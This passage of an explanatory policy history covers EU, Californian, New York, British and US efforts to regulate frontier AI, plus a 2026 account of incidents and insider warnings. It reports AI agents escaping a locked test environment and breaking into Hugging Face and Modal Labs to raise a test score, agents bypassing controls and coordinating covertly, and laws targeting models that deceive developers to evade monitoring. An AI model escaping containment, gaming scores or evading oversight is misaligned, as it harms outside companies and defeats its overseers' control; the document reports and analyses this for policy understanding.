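The Act says little about how a company should assess systemic risk, so the Commission appointed independent experts to work out the details in a code of practice. The chapter on safety and security took them nine months, according to the chairs' statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu, a website that the Future of Life Institute runs.

Bengio was one of the chapter's three chairs. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues' *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) also lists six vice-chairs, including Daniel Privitera, a lead writer of the International AI Safety Report, and Nitarshan Rajkumar, who had helped to set up Britain's AI Safety Institute. People who had spent two years warning governments, or advising them on the warnings, were now drafting the rules. Companies, campaigners and academics could comment on the drafts.

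Under the final version of the code, published in July 2025, developers of the most advanced models must always assess four risks, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. Two of them, weapons of mass destruction and cyberattacks, mainly involve people misusing a model. The third, harmful manipulation, could come from a person or from the model itself. The fourth is loss of control, and the code lists misalignment, deception and power-seeking among its possible causes. A European Commission press release quoted by ASIS International, an association of security professionals, mentioned chemical and biological weapons alongside "risks related to loss of control over the model".

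For each risk, a company has to estimate how likely and how severe the harm would be and decide whether the risk is acceptable. If it isn't, the company must add safeguards and repeat the assessment until it is. The company sets its own standard for acceptable risk but has to explain it to the Commission's AI Office.

The legal duties began to apply on 2 August 2025. The code is voluntary, but ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) describes it as the default way to demonstrate compliance with the legal duties. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it. Meta refused, so it has to show in other ways that it complies with the Act. The Commission has been able to enforce the duties only since 2 August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Companies have until August 2027 to comply for models that were already on the market when the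 duties began.

AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (2025) predicted that the code would probably push companies towards safer practices. Four months of enforcement is too short a time to tell whether that prediction was right.

### SB 1047

California lets outside organisations formally sponsor a bill, which usually means they help to write it and lobby for it. When Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced Senate Bill 1047 in February 2024, one of the sponsors was the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, the lobbying arm of the group that had published the extinction statement. The other two were Encode Justice, a youth organisation, and Economic Security California Action, which campaigns on economic issues.

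SB 1047 covered models that took more than 10²⁶ calculations and more than $100 million of computing to train. No model was that large at the time. Under the version that the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) analysed in June, a developer would have to write a safety plan and make sure it could shut the model down before training began, among other requirements. It could not release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", and from 2028 it would need a certificate from an independent auditor. Companies that rented out large amounts of computing power would have to identify their customers and be able to cut them off.

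Two of the critical harms in the bill, mass-casualty weapons and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, were mainly about misuse. Misalignment came under a third, a model "autonomously engaging in conduct that would constitute a serious or violent felony" if a human did it. The bill exempted harms that people could cause about as easily without AI. The committee's staff noticed that this might have excused stabbings by a robot, because its creator could have stabbed people without it, and they narrowed the exemption.

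Legislators certainly heard the warning in its strongest form, and few laws or bills have a more clearly documented link between the warning and their text. The committee's analysis opened with a letter from AI company employees about loss of control "potentially resulting in human extinction", and quoted both the pause letter and the extinction statement. The California Senate Judiciary Committee wrote that the bill was meant to avoid "the more catastrophic possibilities about which experts have raised alarms".

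The sponsors did not insist on that form, however. Nathan Calvin of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund told KQED, a San Francisco broadcaster, that nobody had to find "AI-terminator-wakes-up-and-kills-everyone scenarios" plausible to support the bill, because the risk of hackers taking down a power grid was reason enough. This was sensible lobbying, but it means that a vote for SB 1047, which the Senate had passed by 32 votes to 1 in May, is weak evidence that a legislator believed in misalignment.

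Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed the bill, while Anthropic and Elon Musk supported it cautiously, according to Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024). OpenAI suggested that companies would leave California, and argued that Congress should set the rules. Wiener called the claim about companies leaving a "tired argument", because the bill applied to anyone selling to Californians. Fortune (2024) also reported that eight members of Congress had asked Governor Gavin Newsom to veto the bill, and that Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker, considered it "well-intentioned but ill informed".

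The California Chamber of Commerce had better arguments. An early version of the bill let developers escape most of the duties by certifying that a model was harmless, but the Chamber objected that they had to do so before training it, when there was nothing to test. The committee removed that provision. The Chamber also objected to the shutdown duty because developers who let anyone download their models cannot switch off copies on other people's computers. The committee limited the duty to copies that the developer controls.

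Wiener made more concessions in August, including dropping a proposed state division for frontier models. In *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, Calvin attributed the changes to productive talks with industry, academics and open-source developers. The legislature passed the amended bill at the end of the month.

### The veto

Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. In *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Newsom, 2024), he objected that the bill selected models by their size and cost and ignored where people used them. He wrote that smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous, so the law could give the public "a false sense of security". He agreed with Wiener that the state "cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe". He listed dangers including deepfakes, threats to infrastructure and lost jobs, but did not mention AI systems escaping human control.

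His stated objection was probably not the decisive one. The law he signed a year later also covers models based on the computing power used to train them, and it exempts companies with revenue of $500 million or less from most of its duties. That should make it less acceptable than SB 1047 to anyone worried about small models. The two differ much more in how much they require companies to do.

On the day of the veto, the bill's sponsors, Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action, said in *Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates* (2024) that the bill had brought AI safety "to forefront of a national movement for action". Their account was generous, given that the bill had been defeated. Senator Scott Wiener was blunter, saying in a statement from his office that companies building extremely powerful technology now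 faced "no binding restrictions from U.S. policymakers".

### SB 53

After the veto, Newsom asked Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace to lead a working group on frontier AI. Their June 2025 report stressed transparency, incident reporting and protection for whistleblowers. They compared AI companies with tobacco companies, which knew that smoking caused cancer and hid it.

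Wiener built Senate Bill 53 around their recommendations. Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action were again sponsors, and the Secure AI Project replaced the Center for AI Safety Action Fund. The Senate passed an early version 37–0. Industry groups still objected, and Wiener narrowed the bill further in September (California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, 2025).

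| | SB 1047, June 2024 | SB 53, before September 2025 | SB 53, as signed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main size test | Over $100 million to train the model | Over $100 million in annual revenue | Over $500 million in annual revenue |
| Ability to shut a model down | Required | Not required | Not required |
| Ban on releasing unreasonably risky models | Yes | No | No |
| Independent audits | From 2028 | From 2030 | None |
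| Deadline for reporting incidents | 72 hours | 15 days | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Maximum penalty | 10% of the cost of training, 30% for repeat offences | $10 million | $1 million per violation |

Newsom signed the bill on 29 September 2025, a year after the veto. A large developer must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, and report the results of its risk assessments when it releases a model. It must also send the state regular summaries of the risks from models it uses only internally. The law protects employees who work on these risks from retaliation if they report serious dangers to the attorney general.

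The statute, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. It lists three ways a model might contribute. Giving expert help with weapons of mass destruction is misuse. "Evading the control of its frontier developer or user" is loss of control. The third, a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, could be either, depending on whether someone deliberately let the model act unsupervised.

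Companies must report any loss of control "causing death or bodily injury". They must also report a model that "uses deceptive techniques against the frontier developer" to get around monitoring, if this happens outside a test and materially raises the risk of catastrophe. The deception clause is closest to alignment researchers' concerns because it applies before anyone is hurt.

One of the September amendments made the other triggers require actual harm. When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, nobody was hurt. Under California's definitions, a company would have to report such a break-in only if the damage passed $1 billion or the model had also deceived its developer in the way the statute describes. Many of the incidents most informative about loss of control could therefore go unreported.

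### Whose law SB 53 is

Legislators plainly had loss of control in mind. The committee's analysis used the boat-racing program that went in circles and the enchanted broom from "The Sorcerer's Apprentice" to explain how a machine can follow its instructions and still cause a disaster. It also described the experiment in which Claude resorted to blackmail, and said that loss of control was one of the concerns behind the extinction statement. The act's opening findings mention the same danger. Newsom was again less specific, referring in *Governor Newsom's SB-53 Signing Message* (Newsom, 2025) to protecting "public safety, cybersecurity, and national security".

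More than 50 organisations registered support for SB 53, including the Future of Life Institute, several AI safety research groups, trade unions, children's charities and Mothers Against Media Addiction. Only nine opposed the bill or wanted it amended, all of them industry or business associations. They still got much of what they wanted. The committee says that Wiener made the September amendments to meet opponents' concerns, so the drafting history is better evidence of influence than the number of organisations on each side.

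Anthropic was the only leading developer listed as a supporter of SB 53. It praised the bill for relying on disclosure rather than "the prescriptive technical mandates that plagued last year's efforts". It also wrote that the bill would formalise practices that it and many other leading companies already followed. The law therefore probably changed companies' conduct little at first. Anthropic expected it to matter later, when competition might tempt companies to cut back on safety.

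Even so, campaigners can claim more credit for SB 53 than for any other binding rule. It grew out of a vetoed bill sponsored by the publisher of the extinction statement, and two of that bill's three sponsors also worked on SB 53. Without the campaigners, California might still have passed an AI law, but it probably wouldn't have included a clause about models evading control.

### New York's RAISE Act

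New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025, while California was still considering SB 53. Alex Bores, a Democrat, sponsored the bill in the Assembly. It was closer to SB 1047 than SB 53 was. It barred developers from releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, required them to report safety incidents within 72 hours, and set fines of up to $10 million, or $30 million for repeat offences. As in SB 1047, a model acting on its own in a way that no user had requested counted as an incident if this showed a greater risk of critical harm. A separate clause covered assistance with weapons of mass destruction.

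Governor Kathy Hochul did not act on the bill for six months. She reportedly threatened to veto it or replace its whole text with California's, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026). Bores negotiated a compromise, and Hochul signed his bill on 19 December 2025 on the condition that lawmakers amend it in the new year. She signed the amended version on 27 March, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026).

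The amendments removed most of the RAISE Act's stricter provisions. They eliminated the ban on releasing dangerous models and reduced the fines. The main duties now apply to developers with more than $500 million in revenue, according to National Law Review's *New York's RAISE Act* (2026). The amended act also follows California's approach to catastrophic risk, including the risk of a model evading control.

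Bores did save some provisions, including the requirement that developers report an incident within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. According to the law firm Davis Polk, New York will also have an office dedicated to the law inside its Department of Financial Services, which can enforce some of the duties alongside the attorney general. Financial regulators are used to demanding documents from large companies, so the office may matter more than the size of the fines.

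The warning influenced the final text less than it influenced Bores's original bill. By December 2025, Hochul could use California's law as a ready-made compromise, and companies had already begun to prepare for it. When Bores ran for Congress, Leading the Future, the industry-backed political fund, made him its first target because of the bill.

### Whether disclosure is enough

Campaigners had asked for a moratorium in the pause letter and for licensing in the Senate, but the California and New York laws require developers to publish documents instead. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #63* called California's SB 53 the "weaker sequel" to a bill that the center's lobbying arm had sponsored. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation feared that Congress would copy California and stop there, and wrote in *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* that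 "mere transparency is insufficient" (Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2025).

The criticism is mostly right. SB 53 sets no standard for how safe a model must be. A company that discovers a serious risk of losing control of its model can release it anyway, if it describes the risk honestly and its plan allows the release. Because the state can fine a company for breaking its own plan, a cautious lawyer may advise the company to promise less in the plan. The maximum fine of $1 million is at most 0.2% of a large developer's annual revenue.

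Defenders of the laws can answer that a company's promises previously depended on its goodwill, and that it is now illegal to break them or to lie about catastrophic risk. Regulators also need information before they can write sensible safety standards. Biden's executive order had made developers report test results to the federal government, but Trump revoked it in January 2025, and the state laws partly fill the gap.

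Some evidence suggests that experts would not have expected stricter rules to achieve much more. Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar (2026), in *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI*, asked 24 American specialists to rate 11 kinds of measure over three rounds. The specialists gave their highest ratings to voluntary standards and incentives to find and disclose risks, and rated mandatory audits and mandatory safety standards among the least promising. But they were judging feasibility as well as desirability, and were not very hopeful about any of the measures. They also answered in January and February 2025, well before AI agents began breaking into other people's systems, and few would have had reason to think that Congress might soon be debating a regulator with the power to block models.

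California has since partly restored what it dropped. In September 2026 Newsom signed Senate Bill 813, under which the state will designate independent organisations to assess the risks of new frontier models, and Assembly Bill 1405, which creates a register of AI auditors. LaCasse gives deadlines of January 2028 and January 2029. Neither law requires developers to be able to shut a model down, as SB 1047 would have. SB 53 may have made these additions easier, as its defenders hoped. But Newsom signed them after a summer of AI-driven attacks, which might have led legislators to act even without SB 53.

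### Washington against the states

The federal government could override all the American state laws, which lawyers call pre-emption. Technology companies have pressed for this, arguing that they cannot follow 50 different sets of rules. In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state AI regulation as part of a budget bill, but in July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it.

President Trump then tried to pre-empt state AI laws without Congress. In December 2025, shortly before Hochul signed the RAISE Act, he issued an executive order that aimed to limit state regulation of AI and, among other things, told the Justice Department to challenge state laws in court. The order put pressure on New York but could not repeal state laws. The privacy group EPIC argues that no president or agency can do so, and it has contested every federal move towards pre-emption since, according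 to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026).

A more serious attempt came on 4 June 2026, when Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a 269-page draft bill that would have frozen state laws on AI development for three years. In exchange, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Musk's xAI would have been audited twice a year, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). The draft was stricter on audits than SB 53.

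House Democrats rejected the trade within hours, and trade unions and consumer groups objected to losing state protections. One safety group thought the draft did too little about the "dangers of advanced AI", according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Advocates who worry about misalignment have a harder choice than consumer groups do. A strong federal law might be worth the loss of SB 53 because it would cover every developer in the country, but a weak one would remove the only binding American rules on loss of control without a comparable replacement.

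Congress had passed no such law by early December 2026, so the state laws stand. Klaassen, Klonick and Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expect the patchwork of state laws to survive after Democrats take control of both chambers in January, though they think a federal standard has become more likely. The RAISE Act is due to take effect on 1 January 2027, before the new Congress meets.

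## Company insiders, the incidents of 2026 and the response of governments

Before the summer of 2026, campaigners who warned legislators about loss of control had to rely on arguments, lists of famous names and laboratory experiments. Between late July and mid-September, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had broken into other companies' computers, more than a thousand AI company employees asked for a way to slow development, and a researcher's resignation post drew over 100 million views. Many bills to control advanced AI came soon afterwards, but not all of them were responses to these events, since some had originated earlier.

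### The incidents

The first shock of the year was about misuse. On 7 April Anthropic revealed that its Mythos model could find and exploit security flaws that had gone unnoticed for nearly two decades, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic then gave classified briefings on their new models to the staff of the House Homeland Security Committee, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic meet with House committee over advanced cyber models*. Committee members had recently seen a demonstration of models with their safeguards bypassed. One called it "very scary", and another said that Congress was "light years behind". They feared that someone would use a model to plan a bombing or a school shooting, which has little to do with misalignment.

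The Trump administration expressed alarm and also changed what companies did, which is the top rung of the outcome ladder. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic suspended two models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and that OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 after officials found that it had similar capabilities. But the administration apparently acted because it feared what people might do with the models.

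The next incidents concerned developers' control of their AI systems. On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped a locked test environment, reached the internet and hacked at least two outside companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, to score higher on a security test. According to PBS, Anthropic also announced break-ins by its own models, the two companies' announcements came about a week apart, and both paused some evaluations. Britain's AI Security Institute also reported an incident in its own testing.

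These agents were misaligned in much the same way as the model that summarised an empty file, pursuing a good score by means nobody had asked for. Thorstad's objection to the wider argument still holds, but this time the misbehaviour happened outside the laboratory, and a person who broke into a company as these agents did would be committing a crime.

### "Pacing the Frontier"

On 28 July, a week after OpenAI's disclosure, employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other companies published an open letter to the US government. The letter had 1,134 signatories at launch (Stan, 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*), and the number later rose to 1,171.

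*Pacing the Frontier* (2026) said that the leading companies believed they could be close to automating AI research. If that happened, capabilities might accelerate "beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems". The signatories asked only that the US government support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for deliberately pacing such research. They argued that competition prevented any company or country from slowing down alone.

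Unlike the signatories of the 2023 extinction statement, the employees named loss of control. But they asked for far less than the pause letter's signatories, who had wanted an immediate halt. The employees asked only for the means to slow down later, and a government could probably meet part of that request by funding research. Fortune called their language "notably careful and slightly vague".

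The letter also had support from company leaders. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, signed it, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. Sam Altman of OpenAI told reporters on Capitol Hill the next day that his company had helped shape the wording, and that he had discussed the need to pace development with White House officials. Some employees used stronger language in their personal comments. Leo Gao of OpenAI compared an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems create ever better ones, to "a runaway nuclear chain reaction". John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, wanted companies to start designing ways to coordinate without waiting for the government.

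The administration's first answer was discouraging. On 8 September Scott Bessent, the Treasury secretary, said "We can't pause", arguing that China would not (Axios, *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, 2026). The employees had not asked for a pause.

### Coxon's resignation

That evening Jacob Coxon announced he was leaving Anthropic. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* describes him as a 27-year-old who had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, working on pretraining, the stage at which a model learns from large amounts of data. He wrote that both companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence" and that the people building AI earnestly believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. He also called on other employees to rethink their work, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's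 *Anthropic worker quits over AI firms ‘gambling with our lives’* (2026).

He thought the companies' safety work was inadequate given the pressure they were under, but he did not accuse them of faking it. He told reporters he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep ahead of its competitors, but he feared that it would, because people under pressure to race "have to cut corners".

Two senior colleagues who had not resigned backed him. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance that AI would kill all humans within a decade at more than 10% and said the company did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team there, said more senior employees tended to be more concerned, according to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026).

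Hubinger's figure is a personal judgement about something that has never happened, so nobody can check it as they could an aircraft's failure rate. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* points out that people inside a lab can use such a number as shorthand for enormous uncertainty, while people outside hear a safety alarm. The second half of his statement matters more to a policymaker, because he was well placed to know whether Anthropic had a plan.

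### Amodei's two essays

On 12 September, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies had to improve their models more slowly. AI was increasingly helping to build the next generation of AI, and he argued that its development could outpace people's ability to understand and control it. He also thought that a more capable group of agents, as misaligned as those that attacked Hugging Face, could have caused catastrophic damage. He worried that within 6 to 12 months such a group might be able to take over the entire internet.

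He proposed three steps:

1. Each leading company gives outside evaluators continuing access, much like an employee's, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic committed itself to this at once.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some of this would need government support, because such coordination can be legally difficult.
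3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Amodei had signed the extinction statement in 2023, but he wrote that a pause had made little sense then. He argued that the models of the time could not act coherently in the world, so studying their alignment would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He thought researchers could now make good use of an extra year or two. This is a fair explanation of what a delay is for, although supporters of the pause letter could reply that the protocols they wanted in 2023 would have been useful in July 2026.

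Altman agreed that weekend, writing that no amount of competitive pressure "should justify recklessness", and asked the government to help with international coordination. Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also responded favourably, according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026). Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells AI chips, thought people were exaggerating the risks.

In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined possible legislation. Developers would have to assess the risks of their models, submit to testing and audits, and accept evaluators inside their companies. The government could block risky training, and developers would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build its successor. Amodei still called a general pause "both infeasible and undesirable". His position is well short of the ban on superintelligence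 that ControlAI and Senator Bernie Sanders want, though all three cite the danger of losing control.

### What the British government admitted

British politicians had started asking about the incidents before Coxon resigned. On 4 September Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, wrote to Kanishka Narayan, the new AI minister. Her letter, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (House of Commons, 2026), asked about the Hugging Face attack and whether companies' voluntary commitments were still enough.

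Three days later Narayan (2026) told Parliament in a written statement, *Artificial intelligence update*, that AI agents had taken "consequential actions beyond what their operators intended", which is close to a definition of misalignment. He wrote that agents had bypassed technical controls and reached systems they were not supposed to reach, and that in one case hundreds of them had coordinated over several days through an unintended channel. He warned that if capabilities advanced faster than the techniques for controlling AI, this could pose a significant risk to public safety and national security.

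Yet he also wrote that existing security practice and comprehensive monitoring "would have almost certainly prevented these incidents". He pointed out that all of them had happened during testing or development. In some cases the people in charge had deliberately reduced the safeguards, set impossible tasks or told the agents they were in a simulation.

The two claims are compatible, but the reassurance is limited. Better containment stops an agent from getting out without changing its willingness to try. It also works only if people use it, and OpenAI, Anthropic and the government's own testing institute had all failed to use it adequately. Narayan himself expected that containment standards would have to rise as models improved. He added that the organisations affected had met their own countries' cyber security standards, so the people running the agents were the obvious ones to act.

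He announced no new legal duties for AI developers. He pointed to £115 million for two programmes, one on AI and biological threats and the other to build the government's ability to respond to incidents involving agents. He also promised to consider whether cyber security guidance should cover autonomous systems more fully. On 23 September Narayan (2026) assured another committee chair, Liam Byrne, that "the full range of potential interventions" remained under consideration. In October the government announced further protective measures in the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026).

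Byrne's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, which has Labour, Conservative and Liberal Democrat members, wanted more. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), which it published on 18 November, cited the incidents and listed ten gaps in Britain's arrangements. For example, companies did not have to report incidents or give the AI Security Institute access to their models, and nobody had adequate power to halt a dangerous release. The committee's recommendations included a legal duty on developers to prevent harm. It named loss of control, misuse and cyberattacks as risks that might outpace people's ability to manage them.

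This is a formal act, the fourth rung of the ladder. It also answers a question Narayan's statement left open, which is who will make companies follow existing practice if that practice would have prevented the incidents.

### President Trump, from "hoax" to "guardrails"

Two days after Amodei's first essay appeared, President Trump dismissed the idea of AI "taking over the World, destroying Humanity" as a hoax. He posted that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. Basu notes in *I am the Hoax Buster* (2026) that Trump put the warnings in the same category as climate change and the investigation into his links with Russia. Altman had met Trump the week before, according to ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'* (2026), so access to the president was not enough to persuade him.

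Trump denied the danger, but the same day he boasted that his administration had stopped Anthropic "from doing bad, or potentially bad" things.

On 29 September Trump gathered technology executives at the White House to sign an accord he called "morally binding". OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed. The one-page text provides for four levels of checks on the companies, including outside assessment and independent board-level supervision, according to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026). *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the accord is voluntary. Amodei called it "a start". David Sacks, an adviser to Trump on AI, said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. The vice-president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of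 regulating them, according to *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026).

The same day, Trump ordered the government to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence", according to The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). Campaigners use "superintelligence" to mean vastly superhuman systems, but official American usage now applies the word to ordinary AI too, so a casual listener could mistake a ban on superintelligence for a ban on chatbots.

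On 4 October Trump announced a task force called the "Super Intelligence Force", led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force'* (2026). The task force later instructed frontier developers to hire outside safety auditors, which went further than anything Congress had passed.

In early November Trump said "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they did not leave America far behind China, according to Reuters' *Trump says AI risks can be managed* (2026). On 19 November he told foreign leaders that the "bad elements" of AI needed careful management but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", Bloomberg reported in *Trump warns against robust regulations* (2026).

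Trump's language about risk thus changed much more in two months than his view of regulation did. The November elections are one plausible reason for the softer language, since AI had become a political liability. AI agents had also begun attacking government websites in the United States and elsewhere. His words in November amount to a weak public commitment, but there is no good evidence that a campaigner got him to make it.

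### Incidents, insiders or preparation

The incidents are the simplest explanation for the autumn's political attention, and the order of events in Britain supports it. Onwurah and Narayan both wrote about the incidents before Coxon's posts, and neither mentioned superintelligence, extinction or a campaign group. The gap of about six weeks after OpenAI's disclosure does little to weaken this explanation, because Parliament and Congress were both away for most of August. But politicians drew different conclusions from the incidents about what to do: Narayan saw a need for better security, Byrne's committee a need for legislation, and Sanders a reason to ban superintelligence.

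Insiders had a clearer effect in the US Senate, where Coxon's resignation was reportedly the main reason for September's bipartisan talks. Yet insiders had given similar warnings before. In January, Amodei published a 38-page essay about the "real danger" of superhuman AI, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he later compared political institutions to Treebeard, the tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to say hello. Mrinank Sharma, who led a safeguards team at Anthropic, had also resigned with a letter saying that "the world is in peril", PC Gamer reported.

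None of these warnings drew a reaction like the one to Coxon's in September. Lichtenberg (2026) asked why in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*. Hubinger's support probably helped, as did the release, five days earlier, of GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI presented as a leap towards human-level AI. Two days before the resignation, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had also written that no lab had solved alignment well enough to keep going at full speed for much longer. The incidents mattered too, because they gave a recent example of a danger that would have sounded speculative in January. Coxon told Axios that they had made the danger evident, and Amodei gave one as a reason for changing his mind.

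The political scientist John Kingdon combined these causes in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984). He argued that governments act when people recognise a problem, somebody has a workable proposal and the political mood is favourable, all at the same time. He called such a moment a policy window. These windows are usually brief, so the people who benefit are usually those who drafted a proposal years earlier and were waiting for a problem to attach it to.

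If earlier advocacy had laid the groundwork in this way, we would expect to find that campaigners helped write some of the autumn's proposals before the incidents.

| Proposal | First public | Sponsors | Campaigners' known part in drafting |
|---|---|---|---|
| US bill on evaluating loss of control | 2025 | Hawley, Blumenthal | None known |
| British off switch for data centres | 18 March 2026 | Sobel and eleven other MPs | ControlAI gave input |
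| US federal framework with audits | 4 June 2026 | Obernolte, Trahan | None known |
| British ban on superintelligence | 8 September 2026 | Sobel | ControlAI wrote it |
| US ban on superintelligence | 23 September 2026 | Sanders, Casar | None known |
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | December 2026 | Beyer, Jacobs, Maloy | None known |

Kingdon's idea fits Britain well. ControlAI had helped Alex Sobel to draft the off switch four months before OpenAI's disclosure. Perrigo was already reporting on the British and American efforts to ban superintelligence in the hours before Coxon's posts, so Coxon's resignation cannot explain those efforts. More than 70 parliamentarians signed ControlAI's letter to the prime minister within three days of the resignation. A group without existing supporters could hardly have gathered so many signatures so quickly. Breese credits Coxon with bringing superintelligence to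 wide public attention, but ControlAI had already recruited many of the politicians who could make use of that attention.

The pattern fits the United States less well. Hawley and Blumenthal had a text ready, as did Obernolte and Trahan, but there is no record that campaigners wrote either text. The Center for AI Policy also had a model bill, but the organization had closed by then.

Insiders may have had more influence on the American bills that came later. Amodei had proposed embedded evaluators in September and a speed limit in November, and the SAFE AI Act contains versions of both. But he pointed out that some bank supervisors already work inside the firms they oversee, so the sponsors could have got the idea of embedded evaluators elsewhere.

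Kingdon's account also helps to explain why so little legislation has passed. The problem was obvious and several proposals existed, but the president opposed strict regulation and Republican leaders would not act before the election. The theory's weakness is that almost any success or failure can be explained afterwards by saying that a window was open or shut. It is more useful for judging how much credit campaigners deserve. Without ControlAI, British officials would very probably still have discussed the incidents, but they would have been much less likely to receive a finished bill to ban superintelligence.

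### Whose interests the warnings serve

In November Sacks called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", in which companies shape regulation for their own benefit. He had earlier described the warnings as the work of a well-funded "Doomer Industrial Complex", and he and his podcast co-hosts had suggested that September's alarm was a coordinated "psyop". Other critics say the companies exaggerate the power of their products to raise their valuations.

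The suspicion is reasonable. A large company can pay for audits more easily than a small one, and a limit on progress could preserve the leader's advantage. Amodei himself wrote that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". Anthropic was then preparing to sell shares to the public. Dave Karpf, who has studied technology executives' manifestos for years, granted that Amodei's concern might be genuine, but in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) he objected to letting the company winning the race set the pace.

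Personal ties add to the unease. Matt Clifford, who prepared the Bletchley summit for Rishi Sunak, has taken a global lobbying role at Anthropic, which Sunak also advises. Onwurah complained to Narayan that Clifford planned to stay on as chair of ARIA, a public body that funds research, much of it on AI.

Trump unintentionally gave one reply to Sacks by asking when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that would "drive them into oblivion and bankruptcy". Rules that would ruin the companies asking for them would be a poor way for those companies to capture a market. Sacks's charge also fits Anthropic's record poorly, because the company supported California's SB 53, which largely exempts smaller competitors.

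Coxon's case differs again because he was not speaking for a company. He left Anthropic two months before any of his shares would have vested, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), and said he had nothing to gain from raising the company's value. He kept his shares in OpenAI, but he probably wasn't trying to raise their price, since he accused OpenAI of gambling with people's lives.

Sacks thinks the AI companies want regulation too much, whereas Alex Bores, who sponsored New York's AI law, thinks they do not really want it. Bores said that technology companies have long said one thing in public while paying lobbyists to do the reverse, and pointed to OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat mandatory outside audits in states including Massachusetts. Both could be partly right if a company prefers one mild national law to several strict state ones. In that case, legislators can learn more from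 the company's lobbying on a particular bill than from its chief executive's essays.

Some of the evidence about the incidents comes from outside the companies. METR investigated the Hugging Face attack and published its findings in August. The AI Security Institute, a UK government body, saw its own agents act in ways it had not intended, stopped the work and published the results of its investigation.

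## Appeals to the United Nations and to China

"Pacing the Frontier", which AI company employees signed, argued that no country could slow down alone. If that is right, British or American laws are not enough, and the warning has to reach governments that have little reason to trust each other. Campaigners and company heads have taken the warning to the United Nations, where nearly every country has a seat. Scientists have also discussed it with colleagues in China. Companies in the United States and China develop almost all leading general-purpose models, according to the United Nations scientific panel on AI.

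### Two petitions

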